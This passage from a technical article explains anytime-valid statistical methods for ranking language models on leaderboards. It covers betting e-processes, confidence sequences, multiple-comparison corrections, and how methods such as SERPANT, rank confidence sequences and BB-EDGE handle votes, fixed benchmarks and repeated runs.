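To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, or after N votes at the latest. No single bet has a positive expected profit, and choosing when to quit can't change that, so the expected wealth at the end is at most 1. Wealth is never negative, so if the gambler reaches 20 units with probability q, the expected wealth is at least 20q. Therefore q is at most 1/20. This bound is the same for every N, so it also holds when there is no limit on the number of votes.

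An evaluator can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every vote and declare A better as soon as it reaches 20. If A is no better than B, the chance of ever making that declaration is at most 5%.

### Two results after 1,000 votes

Suppose the evaluator fixes λ at 0.08 before the first vote. If A wins 540 of 1,000 votes, the gambler has 1.08^540 × 0.92^460, or about 25 units, so the evaluator can declare A better. With 531 wins, the ordinary z is 1.96, at the usual threshold, but the gambler has only about 6 units. Even the best λ chosen in hindsight, 0.062, would have produced only about 7.

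In general, the best constant bet in hindsight yields about e^(z²/2) units, so no constant bet can reach 20 units before z reaches about 2.45. The evaluator still has to fix λ in advance. Someone who picked the best λ anew at each look would see 20 units whenever z reached 2.45, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, z is certain to cross any fixed threshold eventually.

This gambler bets only on A, so the 5% limit applies only to false declarations in A's favour. An evaluator who might declare either model the winner can cover both errors by staking half a unit on each. After 540 wins for A, the stake on A has grown to about 12 units and the stake on B is nearly gone, so the total is below 20. A would need 544 wins for the total to reach 20.

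The gambler's wealth is also a likelihood ratio. Staking 8% on A at even odds is the right bet for someone who thinks A wins 54% of votes. Wealth of 25 means the observed votes are 25 times as probable if A's true share is 54% as if it is 50%. This ratio is also the Bayes factor for those two exact hypotheses.

### Choosing the bet without knowing the gap

The ideal λ is 2p − 1, but p is what the evaluator is trying to find out. A poor guess is expensive, as the same 540 wins in 1,000 votes show:

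| Fraction staked on A (λ) | Wealth after 1,000 votes |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.1 |
| 0.04 | 11 |
| 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.12 | 11 |
| 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 |

Staking twice the ideal fraction loses the whole advantage, and staking more leads to ruin.

One solution is to divide the money among several bets. If five gamblers each start with a fifth of a unit and each use one of the first five bets in the table, they end with about 10 units in total. Ville's inequality applies to their combined wealth because none of their games is favourable if A is no better. Together they always have at least a fifth of what the best of the five bets would have produced from a full unit. If A's true share is 54%, making up that factor of five takes about 500 more votes on average. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and it can combine infinitely many bets.

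The other solution is to let the gambler change λ before each vote, as long as each choice depends only on earlier votes. A simple rule is to stake a fraction (W − L)/(W + L + 2) of current wealth on A, or on B if the number is negative. After 60 wins in 100 votes, the gambler stakes about 20%. This rule always ends with the same wealth as a mixture that spreads the money evenly over every λ from −1 to 1. For 540 wins in 1,000 votes, the final wealth is only 0.97 units, because the mixture bets most of its money on gaps far larger than those between close rivals.

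*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) recommends adaptive stakes that shrink as data accumulate and are larger when the results vary little. For evenly split votes, this rule sets the stake at about 3% on the thousandth vote. All such rules keep the 5% limit, even when the stakes are chosen badly, but they differ in how soon they detect a real gap. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) identifies the choice of bets as the main influence on performance.

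### From tests to a confidence sequence

So far the gambler has tested only whether A is better, but leaderboard readers also want a range for the gap. To get one, the evaluator runs a separate game for every share m of the votes that A might truly have. In the game for m, a win for A multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(1 − m) and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λm, which makes the game fair if A's true share is m. At any moment, the evaluator keeps every m whose game has not reached 20 units.

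Running infinitely many games requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because an error occurs only if the evaluator rejects the true share, and only one game tests that value. The probability that this game's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

The resulting series of intervals, one for each number of votes, is a confidence sequence. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes it from a series of ordinary intervals by the position of the words "for all". For all sample sizes, the ordinary 95% interval at that size has a 95% chance of containing the true value, whereas a confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value for all sample sizes simultaneously.

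Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula based on a mixture of bets. For n votes and 95% confidence, the interval is A's observed share plus or minus

(1/n) × √[(n/4 + ρ) × ln((n/4 + ρ) / (0.05² × ρ))].

The evaluator chooses ρ in advance, and this choice sets the sample size at which the interval is narrowest relative to an ordinary one. That size is 1,000 votes for a ρ of about 30, and 10,000 votes for a ρ of about 304. With a ρ of 30 and 1,000 votes, n/4 + ρ is 280 and the logarithm is about 8.2, so the half-width is √(280 × 8.2)/1,000, or 4.8 percentage points. Half-widths at three sample sizes, in percentage points, are:

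| Votes | Fixed-sample interval | Confidence sequence tuned for 1,000 votes | Confidence sequence tuned for 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The confidence sequence, when tuned for 1,000 votes, is 55% wider than the ordinary interval at 1,000 votes and 82% wider at 100,000. On Arena's scale, under the same assumptions as the rough formula 681/√n, its half-width is about 33 points at 1,000 votes, compared with 22 for the ordinary interval, and about 11 points at 10,000 votes, compared with 7.

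With 540 wins for A in 1,000 votes, this interval runs from 49.2% to 58.8% and includes a tie, even though the gambler who staked 8% on A had already passed 20 units. That gambler bet only on A and happened to choose a stake that matched the gap. The interval protects against errors in both directions and must allow for gaps of many sizes, so it would exclude a tie only if A had at least 548 wins.

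The choice of ρ has only a modest effect on the interval's width. Howard and colleagues calculate that the half-width is about 3.0 standard errors at the sample size for which the evaluator tuned ρ, and about 3.6 at 100 times that size. The law of the iterated logarithm makes some rise unavoidable. They give another formula whose threshold rises at the slowest rate the law allows. But for votes, its half-width is about 4.1 standard errors at 1,000 votes, and it doesn't become narrower than the first formula's until about 100 million votes, more than ten times the total for Arena's whole text leaderboard. They recommend mixtures like the first formula for most practical work.

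Anytime-valid intervals have more room for improvement when scores aren't simple wins and losses. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting intervals did about as well as older anytime-valid intervals on data like even coin tosses, and much better on scores that varied little. Betting intervals could therefore help with benchmarks that grade each answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

Arena's scores need a further step because they come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes on hundreds of models. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops large-sample confidence sequences for problems of this kind, where exact intervals may not exist. Their guarantee is approximate and may not hold when a model has only a few votes.

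### Averaging and multiplying evidence

The gambler's wealth at a single planned look is an e-value, which is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running measure that remains an e-value no matter when someone stops. Both grow as evidence against the null hypothesis accumulates, whereas a p-value shrinks.

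The ideas behind these methods date to the 1940s, when Abraham Wald used likelihood ratios for sequential testing. Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed confidence sequences and the method of mixtures in the 1960s and 1970s. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later rebuilt probability theory on betting games. Since about 2020, Vovk, Shafer, Peter Grünwald, Aaditya Ramdas and others have developed a general theory of e-values.

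E-values are easy to combine. Their average is also an e-value, even if they come from overlapping data, because if each has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average. Suppose one set of votes counts towards three subject rankings, and bets on A yield 45, 15 and 6 units. The average is 22, so the evaluator can conclude that A is better in at least one subject without working out how much the three results overlap. By contrast, the average of dependent p-values is not generally a valid p-value, although Chugg and colleagues note that twice the average is.

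Evaluators can multiply e-values from successive studies, even if they decided to run the second study because of the first. Suppose A wins 531 of 1,000 votes, which gives an e-value of 5.8 with λ at 0.08. This is promising but inconclusive, so the evaluator collects another 1,000 votes, of which A wins 530. The second batch gives an e-value of about 5, and the product is about 29, enough to declare A better.

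Chugg and colleagues use the example of a clinical trial to explain why p-values fail here. The trial has 50 patients and ends with a p-value of 0.1, which looks encouraging, so the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. Combining the p-values from the two batches in the usual way is invalid, and so is calculating a new p-value from all 80 patients, because the second batch was added only because of the first result. Even if the boss decides against more patients, the first p-value can be invalid if a different result would have led to more.

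Analysts can multiply e-values only if each new one is valid given everything that came before. They therefore can't multiply two e-values from the same votes, because that would count the evidence twice.

Converting between e-values and p-values is possible but loses evidence. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, so an e-value of 25 becomes a p-value of 0.04, although an ordinary one-sided test of 540 wins in 1,000 gives about 0.006. Patra and Jha list a family of conversions from p-values to e-values, one of which divides 0.5 by the square root of p. With this conversion, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

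The evaluator can declare a winner if the wealth has ever passed 20, even if it has since fallen, because Ville's inequality covers all moments at once. But the peak wealth is not an e-value, so the evaluator can't average it or multiply it with later results without first correcting it. One correction takes the square root of the peak and subtracts 1, so a peak of 100 units becomes an e-value of 9.

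### What the guarantee costs

An evaluator who could have fixed the sample size in advance doesn't need the flexibility of a confidence sequence, which requires more votes than an ordinary interval. To estimate a share near 50% to within one percentage point, an ordinary interval takes about 9,600 votes. The confidence sequence takes about 23,000 if the evaluator tuned it for that sample size, and about 29,000 if they tuned it for 1,000 votes.

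Patra and Jha measured the loss of power in their simulated two-group study, in which they looked at the results after every ten people per group. The true effect was 0.2 standard deviations, and they declared an effect when an e-process reached 20:

| People per group | Effect detected by the e-process so far | Effect detected by a single test planned for that size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 52% |
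| 400 | 48% | 81% |

The e-process needs a larger maximum sample than a single planned test but often stops earlier. By 1,000 people per group, it had detected the effect in 92% of studies. A single planned test needs about 570 per group to match that rate. Among the studies in which the e-process detected the effect, half had stopped by about 390 per group.

Critics can fairly call this too cautious. When there was no effect, the same e-process gave a false positive in only 2.2% of studies, less than half the permitted 5%. Patra and Jha give three reasons. Ville's inequality allows for monitoring that never ends, but their study stopped at 1,000 per group. Wealth could also pass 20 and fall back unnoticed between looks. Finally, the mixture put some of its weight on effects much larger or smaller than those likely to occur.

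The first of these reasons matters less for a leaderboard with no end date. Howard and colleagues prove that their mixture formulas can't be improved in general, because for some data the chance of an error over unlimited time can be arbitrarily close to 5%. Over a realistic range of votes, the chance can still be lower. By Siegmund's approximation, the confidence sequence tuned for 1,000 votes has about a 2% chance of wrongly excluding a tie when monitored continuously from the 1,000th to the 10,000th vote.

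An evaluator who was certain to stop at 10,000 votes could use a constant threshold of about 2.84 standard errors over that range, while the confidence sequence requires between 3.04 and 3.25. Most of the extra width compared with the usual 1.96 therefore comes from checking the results continuously, and allowing the checks to continue indefinitely adds only a little more.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) argue in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that Ville's inequality certifies that a method is valid, but not that it is good at finding real differences. For example, a gambler who never bets always has 1 unit, which is a valid e-process but can never provide evidence of a difference. They show that likelihood ratios are more predictable because, if the assumed alternative is correct, the average number of observations needed to reach c units is roughly ln(c) divided by the average growth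 in log wealth per observation.

If A's true share is 54% and λ is 0.08, the bet takes about 940 votes on average to reach 20 units. A single one-sided test needs about 970 votes for just an 80% chance of success, so a well-chosen bet needs no extra votes on average. But if A's true share is 52%, the same bet has about a 30% chance of not reaching 20 units within 10,000 votes, while a single test with that many votes would miss the difference only about 1% of the time. The efficiency lost to anytime validity therefore depends heavily on how well the evaluator can guess the gap.

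Choosing questions well can reduce the number an evaluation needs. In *CELEUS*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues build anytime-valid intervals for language-model benchmarks from e-processes. Their method asks the most informative questions and estimates the answers to the rest, while keeping the overall score unbiased. It reached a target precision with 54–62% fewer questions than the methods they compared it with. They also observe that earlier methods of this type are not generally anytime-valid, so their stated coverage may fail when evaluators keep updating the interval to decide when to stop.

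The strictness is easiest to defend when the person who decides when to stop also profits from the result. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider a drug company that pays a fixed cost to start a trial, chooses when to end it, and receives a reward that depends on the data. They show that a company with an ineffective drug cannot expect a profit, whatever its stopping rule, if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

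For example, a regulator could pay a company 20 times the entry cost if wealth reaches 20 units. A company with a useless drug would reach 20 units at most 5% of the time, so on average it would at best recover its costs. If the regulator instead paid the same reward for the first significant result in an ordinary test, and the company could check the data 100 times, the same company would receive more than seven times its entry cost on average. A model developer who chooses the day of an announcement has a similar incentive.

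Two further objections concern the meaning of an e-value. First, it is not unique, since Chugg and colleagues concede that two analysts who choose different bets can report different amounts of evidence from the same votes. P-values and Bayes factors also depend on the analyst's choices, but there is wider agreement on what makes one p-value test better than another. Second, low wealth doesn't show that two models are equal, because bad bets can also cause it. To support a claim that the models are nearly equal, an evaluator can check whether the confidence sequence contains only differences too small to matter.

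## Ranking many models under constant monitoring

A bet on model A against model B tests one comparison, but a leaderboard compares every pair of models it lists. M models form M(M − 1) ordered pairs, counting "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" separately. If an evaluator gave each of hundreds of ordered pairs its own imaginary gambler and declared a difference whenever any gambler reached 20 units, at least one false declaration would be likely. The evaluator therefore has to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false declaration among all the comparisons.

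The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the comparisons. Each gambler then needs 20 × M(M − 1) units instead of 20. For a long leaderboard this threshold is enormous, but a well-chosen bet grows exponentially, so the number of votes needed rises only with the threshold's logarithm. If A's true share of the votes against B is 54% and the gambler stakes 8% on A, the average requirements are:

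| Models on the leaderboard | Units needed | Votes needed between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1,150 |
| 6 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 7,600 | 2,800 |
| 427 | 3.6 million | 4,700 |

The last row has as many models as Arena's text leaderboard. Monitoring every pair of them takes only about four times as many votes per pair as monitoring two models alone, but Arena's 9.2 million votes come to about 102 per pair. With 102 votes, even a well-chosen bet would usually reach 3.6 million units only if one model won about 77% of them. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 210 points, about eight times the gap between first place and tenth.

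Three methods published in 2026 use votes or questions more economically. Each suits a different kind of data.

### Live votes with chosen matches

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SERPANT, a method for leaderboards based on pairwise votes. With M models, it applies the Bonferroni correction by testing each ordered pair at a level of 5% divided by M(M − 1). It needs fewer votes because it chooses which models to compare next, as in a tournament, and concentrates on the pairs that are hardest and most important to separate.

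Choosing matches by looking at the results would invalidate an ordinary interval, but an e-process stays valid because each bet only has to be fair given everything that happened before it. If A and B are equally good, the next voter is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever led the organisers to pick that match. This requires each new question to be a fresh draw from the same stream, because otherwise the organisers could favour a model by choosing when it plays.

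The paper claims that stopping early brings "substantial cost savings" in human votes. On a leaderboard with ten models, each gambler needs 1,800 units to settle a pair. By a rough calculation, with the ideal stake, this takes about 370 votes if one model wins 60% of them, 2,300 if it wins 54%, and 37,500 if it wins 51%. An arena that gave every pair the same number of votes would have to either collect about a hundred times as many as the 60% pair needs or leave the 51% pair undecided. The savings therefore depend on how many of the arena's pairs are lopsided.

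When the evidence for A over B and for B over C has passed the threshold, SERPANT certifies both results and adds A over C without further votes. This step assumes that voters' preferences are consistent. In principle, A could usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A, in which case no ranking would fit the votes.

### Eliminating whole rankings

Cycles of this kind cannot occur when all models answer the same questions and the leaderboard ranks them by average score. Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences use this fact while the evidence is still accumulating, rather than afterwards.

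For every ordered pair of models, the method averages the wealth of five gamblers, who respectively stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of their money on the first model outscoring the second on the next question. If the questions are random draws from an unlimited supply, these bets work like bets on votes, except that the gamblers' wealth stays the same when both models answer correctly or both fail.

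On a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, the evaluator first puts them in random order, and the odds account for how many remain. For example, suppose model A has 20 more correct answers than model B after 800 of 1,000 questions. If A were not better on the whole benchmark, B would have to outscore A by at least 20 on the last 200 questions, or at least 0.1 per question on average. Fair odds under that hypothesis therefore favour B, so a gambler who backs A makes a small profit even when the models tie on the next question.

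The method then considers every possible ranking of the models, including ties. Three models have 13 possible rankings. For each ranking, the method averages the wealth of the gamblers whose claims contradict it. When this average reaches 20, the method permanently eliminates the ranking. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, so by Ville's inequality, the true ranking has at most a 5% chance of ever being eliminated.

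An example with three models shows the advantage over the Bonferroni correction. Suppose the gamblers have reached these amounts, and those who bet the other way have nothing left:

| Claim | Wealth |
|---|---|
| A is better than C | 120 |
| A is better than B | 84 |
| B is better than C | 10 |

Three models form six ordered pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 120, and A's advantage over B falls short of it. The method can still eliminate all eight of the 13 rankings that put B level with or above A. Six of the eight also put C level with or above A, so the 120 units count against them too, and their averages are at least 35. The other two put C last. The ranking B, A, C contradicts three claims, whose wealth averages 84/3 = 28. The ranking with A and B tied above C contradicts four, whose wealth averages 84/4 = 21. Every surviving ranking has A above B, so the method certifies that A is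 better.

Its reports contain only what all surviving rankings agree on. As long as the true ranking survives, every statement in every report is correct, however often people look. The reports can include:

- **Rank intervals.** If the method has certified two of 20 models as better than A and eleven as worse, A's rank is between 3 and 9.
- **Top-k sets.** A model is certainly in the top three if its worst possible rank is 3, and certainly outside if its best possible rank is 4.
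- **Tiers.** A model's tier is one more than the length of the longest chain of certified comparisons above it, so a model in the third tier ranks third at best.

Tiers are easy to misread because a model can be placed above another without evidence that it is better. If the only certified comparison is that A beats B, an untested model C shares the first tier with A and so sits above B.

Eight models have 545,835 possible rankings and twenty have about 2.7 × 10²¹, so checking them one by one is impractical on most leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo instead use integer programming, which searches for a surviving ranking without listing them all. A complete run with twenty models took about eight seconds of computing time. Their faster shortcut never certifies less than the Bonferroni correction, but in their tests it certified almost nothing more.

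In simulations with six models, the exact method certified about 7% more true comparisons than the Bonferroni correction after 500 questions, and at most 3% more after 4,000. The choice of stakes mattered much more. For six models about 2 percentage points apart, always staking 25% proved only 7 of the 15 true differences after 20,000 questions, whereas the mixture of five stakes proved 14.

### How much of a real leaderboard the data support

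In Khosravi and Huo's simulation of six tied models, the exact method had an error rate of 1.6%, well below the permitted 5%, but the size of this gap depends on the bets and the number of models. In another simulation, with four tied models, a fixed stake of 50% and a permitted error rate of 20%, the method eliminated the true ranking in 18.4% of runs.

To see how much a real leaderboard could certify, they used the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 395 models and checked the standings after every 1% of each benchmark. This is the share of the true differences that the shortcut had certified at the halfway point:

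| Benchmark | Questions | Twenty highest-scoring models | All 395 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 50% | 86% |
| HellaSwag (completing sentences) | 10,042 | 49% | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 22% | 78% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 1,267 | 2% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 1,172 | 0% | 48% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 17% | 55% |

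The number of questions explains much of this. Half of ARC-Challenge is fewer than 600 questions, too few to separate any two of the twenty strongest models with confidence. Even on MMLU, after about 7,000 questions, these models formed only three tiers on average, and the best and worst possible ranks of a typical model were nine or ten places apart. The top places, which attract the most attention, are the hardest to certify. When the researchers instead picked twenty models spread evenly over the leaderboard, they could certify 91% of the differences on MMLU after the same number of questions.

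By the end of each benchmark, rank confidence sequences had certified between 82% and 99% of the differences among the top twenty models. An ordinary method with a correction for multiple comparisons certified only 55–58% on MMLU. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the two methods define "better" differently. Rank confidence sequences compare scores on the benchmark's own questions, and those scores are fully known once the models have answered every question. The ordinary method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so some uncertainty always remains. A certified lead on MMLU's 14,042 questions therefore does not show that the model would also lead on new ones.

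With a single planned look halfway through, the anytime-valid method performed about as well as the strongest ordinary method. It certified at least as large a share of the differences among the top twenty models on five of the six benchmarks, and a share 4 percentage points smaller on TruthfulQA. When the look came a quarter of the way through, its share was up to 8 points smaller.

#### Dropping models early

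An evaluator can stop testing a model at any time, for any reason based on the scores so far. The method then freezes the wealth of the bets on that model and keeps using the frozen value, and the guarantee still holds.

An evaluator who only wants to know which models are in the top three can drop most models on a long leaderboard almost immediately. Khosravi and Huo identified the top three of all 395 models with 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, the same task took 31% of their evaluation, because a larger share of them were close to third place. The 395-model task still took about four times as much evaluation in total, since 6.2% of 395 full evaluations is about 24, while 31% of twenty is about 6.

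On the other five benchmarks, testing all 395 models took 15% to 47% of a full evaluation. On four of them, a few models still had an unclear status at the end, and on TruthfulQA about nine did. In a simulation with twenty models, dropping each model once its status was clear took 22% of a full evaluation, while continuing with all of them until the last was clear took 84%.

The researchers also tried a group-sequential design with ten planned looks and Pocock's constant threshold on those twenty models. At about the same cost, it settled the top three in 56% of runs, compared with 99% for their own method. This version did not correct for multiple comparisons, and 2.7% of its runs contained an error. Adding a Bonferroni correction reduced the 56% to 3%.

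### Repeated runs of the same questions

Because models' answers vary between runs, rankings can change even when the questions stay the same. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* evaluated ten open models on GSM8K 20 times. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20 combined. All the reversals occurred among three closely matched models.

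The BB-EDGE method keeps the questions fixed and compares the average scores models would get on them over many runs. People may check the results after each complete run, but not partway through one.

#### How equal models can produce a false winner

Methods designed for a stream of interchangeable questions can fail on a fixed benchmark. Suppose models A and B are equally good overall, but A gets 70% of the first 50 questions right and B only 30%, while the next 50 favour B by the same margin. A gambler who bets half of their wealth on A at each question will typically pass 20 units after about 22 questions. The evaluator then declares A the winner, even though the models are tied on the full benchmark. Shuffling the questions prevents this, which is why Khosravi and Huo require a random order.

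Waiting for the end of the run does not help if the stakes give some questions more weight than others. For example, a benchmark might have one dialogue with eight questions and another with two. If A scores 10 percentage points higher than B on the long dialogue and 40 points lower on the short one, its overall advantage is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. A gambler who stakes the same sum on B in each dialogue can expect to gain more on the short one than they lose on the long one, and so to profit even though the models are tied. If the stake on the long dialogue is four times as large, the expected gain and loss cancel.

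BB-EDGE therefore makes each stake proportional to the number of questions in the dialogue. BB-EDGE proves that no other way of dividing the stakes removes the expected profit for every pattern of strengths and weaknesses that adds up to a tie.

The evaluator must also treat a dialogue as a single block because its questions are linked. A model that misunderstands the first message may fail all the questions that follow, and a method that treats these failures as independent counts one misunderstanding several times. The evaluator must define the blocks before seeing the results.

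To test the effect of both problems, the researchers adapted SERPANT to fixed benchmarks and simulated ten models on 100 questions, with up to 100 runs. They measured how often each method ever certified a false difference:

| Simulated questions | Adapted SERPANT | BB-EDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with equal gaps on every question | 0.6% | 0% |
| Linked in groups of five | 39% | 0% |
| Independent, with gaps that vary between questions | 57% | 0% |
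| Linked, with gaps that vary | 90% | 0% |

These failures don't discredit SERPANT as a method for live votes, because it was not designed for fixed benchmarks. In the first row, where its assumptions hold, it was also faster than BB-EDGE, certifying the four best models after an average of 19 runs compared with 24. The adapted SERPANT still made too many errors with linked questions, even when it could report only after complete runs.

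#### From two runs to a ranking

BB-EDGE corrects for multiple comparisons with e-Holm, a rule less strict than Bonferroni's. The threshold starts at 20 units and rises by the shortfall of every comparison still below 20. If three comparisons stand at 50, 15 and 2 units, the threshold is 20 + 5 + 18 = 43, so the first passes. It would fail under Bonferroni's rule, which sets the threshold at 60. As more comparisons pass 20 units, the e-Holm threshold falls for the rest.

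On GSM8K, BB-EDGE certified 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs. The fastest alternative with the same guarantee needed six. The only difference is that the alternative doesn't use how predictable the models' answers are. After 20 runs, Gemma-4-E4B, Llama-3.1-8B and MiMo-7B were still tied.

A certified difference can still be small. Granite-4.1-8B came first on GSM8K, and BB-EDGE certified its lead over Phi-4, which was only 0.7 percentage points. Evaluators can set a minimum difference in advance, and with a minimum of 1 point, BB-EDGE no longer certified that lead. Gemma and MiMo were 0.8 points apart, but BB-EDGE did not decide between them even without a minimum, presumably because their scores varied more between runs.

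On ACEBench, a test of how well models use software tools, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest average scores, but BB-EDGE could not determine which was better after 20 runs. In a table sorted by score, one of them would have appeared to be the winner.

The guarantee depends on independence between runs and between blocks, which nobody can check from a table of scores. The researchers warn that using different random seeds is not enough if, for example, the runs share a cache. If an evaluator isn't sure the blocks are independent, the safe choice is to treat each complete run as one block, but this makes certification much slower. On ACEBench, BB-EDGE certified the four best models after four runs, while the version with one block per run had not certified them after 20.

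### Matching the method to the leaderboard

The three methods limit the chance of any false declaration to 5%, but they account for different sources of chance:

| Method | Data | What varies by chance | When people may look |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERPANT | Votes between two models | Voters and their questions | After any vote |
| Rank confidence sequences | All models answer the same questions | The order or choice of questions | After any question |
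| BB-EDGE | Repeated runs of a fixed benchmark | Models' answers from run to run | After any complete run |

An arena with live votes needs a method like SERPANT. For a benchmark that every model takes once, rank confidence sequences show which model scored higher on that occasion, but not whether the order would hold in another run. BB-EDGE tests whether it would, but requires several runs. For a leaderboard's rankings to generalise to new questions as well as new runs, the analysis would have to account for random variation in both.

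A certified result is permanent under rank confidence sequences but not under BB-EDGE. BB-EDGE uses each gambler's current wealth, so a comparison can lose its certificate after a bad run, even though the guarantee also covers the earlier announcement.

An evaluator who cares only about first place can use the sequential model confidence sets of Arnold and colleagues (2026). According to Khosravi and Huo, these sets certify which models may be the best at any moment but give no ranks below first. This is enough for most announcements of a winner. If several models remain in the set, no developer can yet claim first place.

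### Gaps that fall short

Published leaderboards contain many gaps that would not meet these standards. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala tests whether a benchmark has enough questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours fail this test even if the results are checked only once. Allowing for constant monitoring multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.15, so a fifth gap fails.

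The fifth gap, 1.9 points between fifth and sixth place, is still well supported. Its z is about 4, and the confidence sequences in the previous section typically require between 3.0 and 3.6. The gap is labeled "unresolved" because an 80% chance of certifying it under constant monitoring requires about 12,400 questions, roughly 400 more than the benchmark has. A new study of the same size would have slightly less than that chance.

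Kotawala compared five models from an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on four benchmarks, making 40 pairwise comparisons. Eleven were unresolved with a single look, and 14 were unresolved under constant monitoring. Every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved even with a single look, and every gap above 5 points was resolved.

Correlations between questions can matter more than monitoring. When Kotawala accounted for MMLU-Pro's questions coming from 14 subjects, six of the nine gaps were unresolved, though this calculation assumed a single look. The fourth-placed model led the fifth by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But most of the lead came from particular subjects, so detecting it with the correction would take 13,621 questions. The correction is appropriate for a claim about general knowledge, since a different choice of subjects could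 have produced a much smaller lead, but unnecessary for a claim about only those 14 subjects.

In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao used a betting e-process to compare four ways of running the same family of models under a time limit, such as giving one quick answer or generating several. Different strategies led on different tasks and deadlines, but none of the leads was significant. The largest e-value was 3.675, while significance required 20 for a single comparison and 1,440 with a Bonferroni correction for all of them.

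This result reflects the size of the study more than the strategies themselves. In the comparison with the largest e-value, only three of 120 questions separated the two strategies. A bet at even odds can at most double on each such question, so three questions could produce at most 8 units. Reaching 20 takes at least five such questions, and reaching 1,440 takes at least eleven. Evaluators can do this calculation before they start to see which comparisons have no chance of succeeding.

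### Models that join later

Public leaderboards keep adding models, but rank confidence sequences require a fixed list. A new model changes every possible ranking, so the evaluator can't add it and keep using the old wealth and thresholds. One solution Khosravi and Huo suggest is to set aside part of the 5% for future entrants.

BB-EDGE includes a detailed plan of this kind. The evaluator divides the 5% among the initial leaderboard and all later additions, so the shares never total more than 5%. The evaluator compares each new model only with those already listed, using their stored results, and earlier certificates remain valid.

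For example, stage v could receive 5%/(v(v + 1)), which gives the initial leaderboard 5% × 1/2 and the first new model 5% × 1/6. At the hundredth stage, a single comparison would need about 202,000 units instead of 20. In a live arena, with A's true share at 54%, that would take about 3,800 votes instead of 940, before any correction for the number of older models. New models would face a stricter test than earlier ones, although the number of votes needed would rise slowly.

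This plan assumes that the decision to add a model does not depend on the results. A new release usually meets this condition, but a developer could break it by waiting until the leader's stored score happened to be low, or by privately testing ten variants on the same benchmark and entering the best one.

When organisers add questions, the scores measure something new, so BB-EDGE discards the old evidence and starts again with another share of the 5%. In simulations where a benchmark grew from 40 questions to 70 and then 100, restarting made BB-EDGE slower at first than staying with the original 40, but it later caught up because each run of the longer benchmark provided more evidence.

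### Questions chosen along the way

Evaluators can save money by asking the questions that best separate the models still in contention. Rank confidence sequences don't allow this, because a question chosen based on earlier results is no longer a random draw. An evaluator who noticed that model A was good at algebra could keep asking about algebra until A's lead looked decisive.

CELEUS, Zhou and colleagues' method for measuring one model at a time, corrects for such choices by giving more weight to questions that were unlikely to be selected. Khosravi and Huo call this weighting a natural extension of their own method, but they have not worked it out for rankings. On a fixed benchmark, a paused model can return only after answering all the questions it missed, so the pause saves nothing.

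SERPANT can choose its matches freely but tests each pair of models separately, and an average pair has received 102 votes. An e-process based on the Bradley–Terry model could also use votes from the two models' matches against shared opponents. Kotawala lists developing one as future work.

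## Forecasting benchmarks with unresolved questions

When two models are equally good, an arena's next vote is as likely to go to one as to the other. In a forecasting benchmark, some answers become known months before others, and how soon depends partly on what the answer is, so the questions that resolve first can favor one model. An early lead can therefore be misleading even when there are so many questions that chance hardly matters.

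### Why "yes" tends to come first

Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by December 31?", and each event has a true probability of 30%. Model A correctly answers 30% every time, and model B always answers 50%. A question resolves as "yes" on the day its event happens, but it can't resolve as "no" until the deadline, because the event could still happen before then.

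Most forecasting benchmarks use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. If the events are spread evenly over the year, about 15 will have happened by the middle of it:

| Date | Resolved questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midyear | 15 "yes" | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| After the deadline | 30 "yes", 70 "no" | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 | 0.25 |

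B leads by a wide margin until the last day of the year, and then A wins. With 10,000 questions the midyear scores would be the same.

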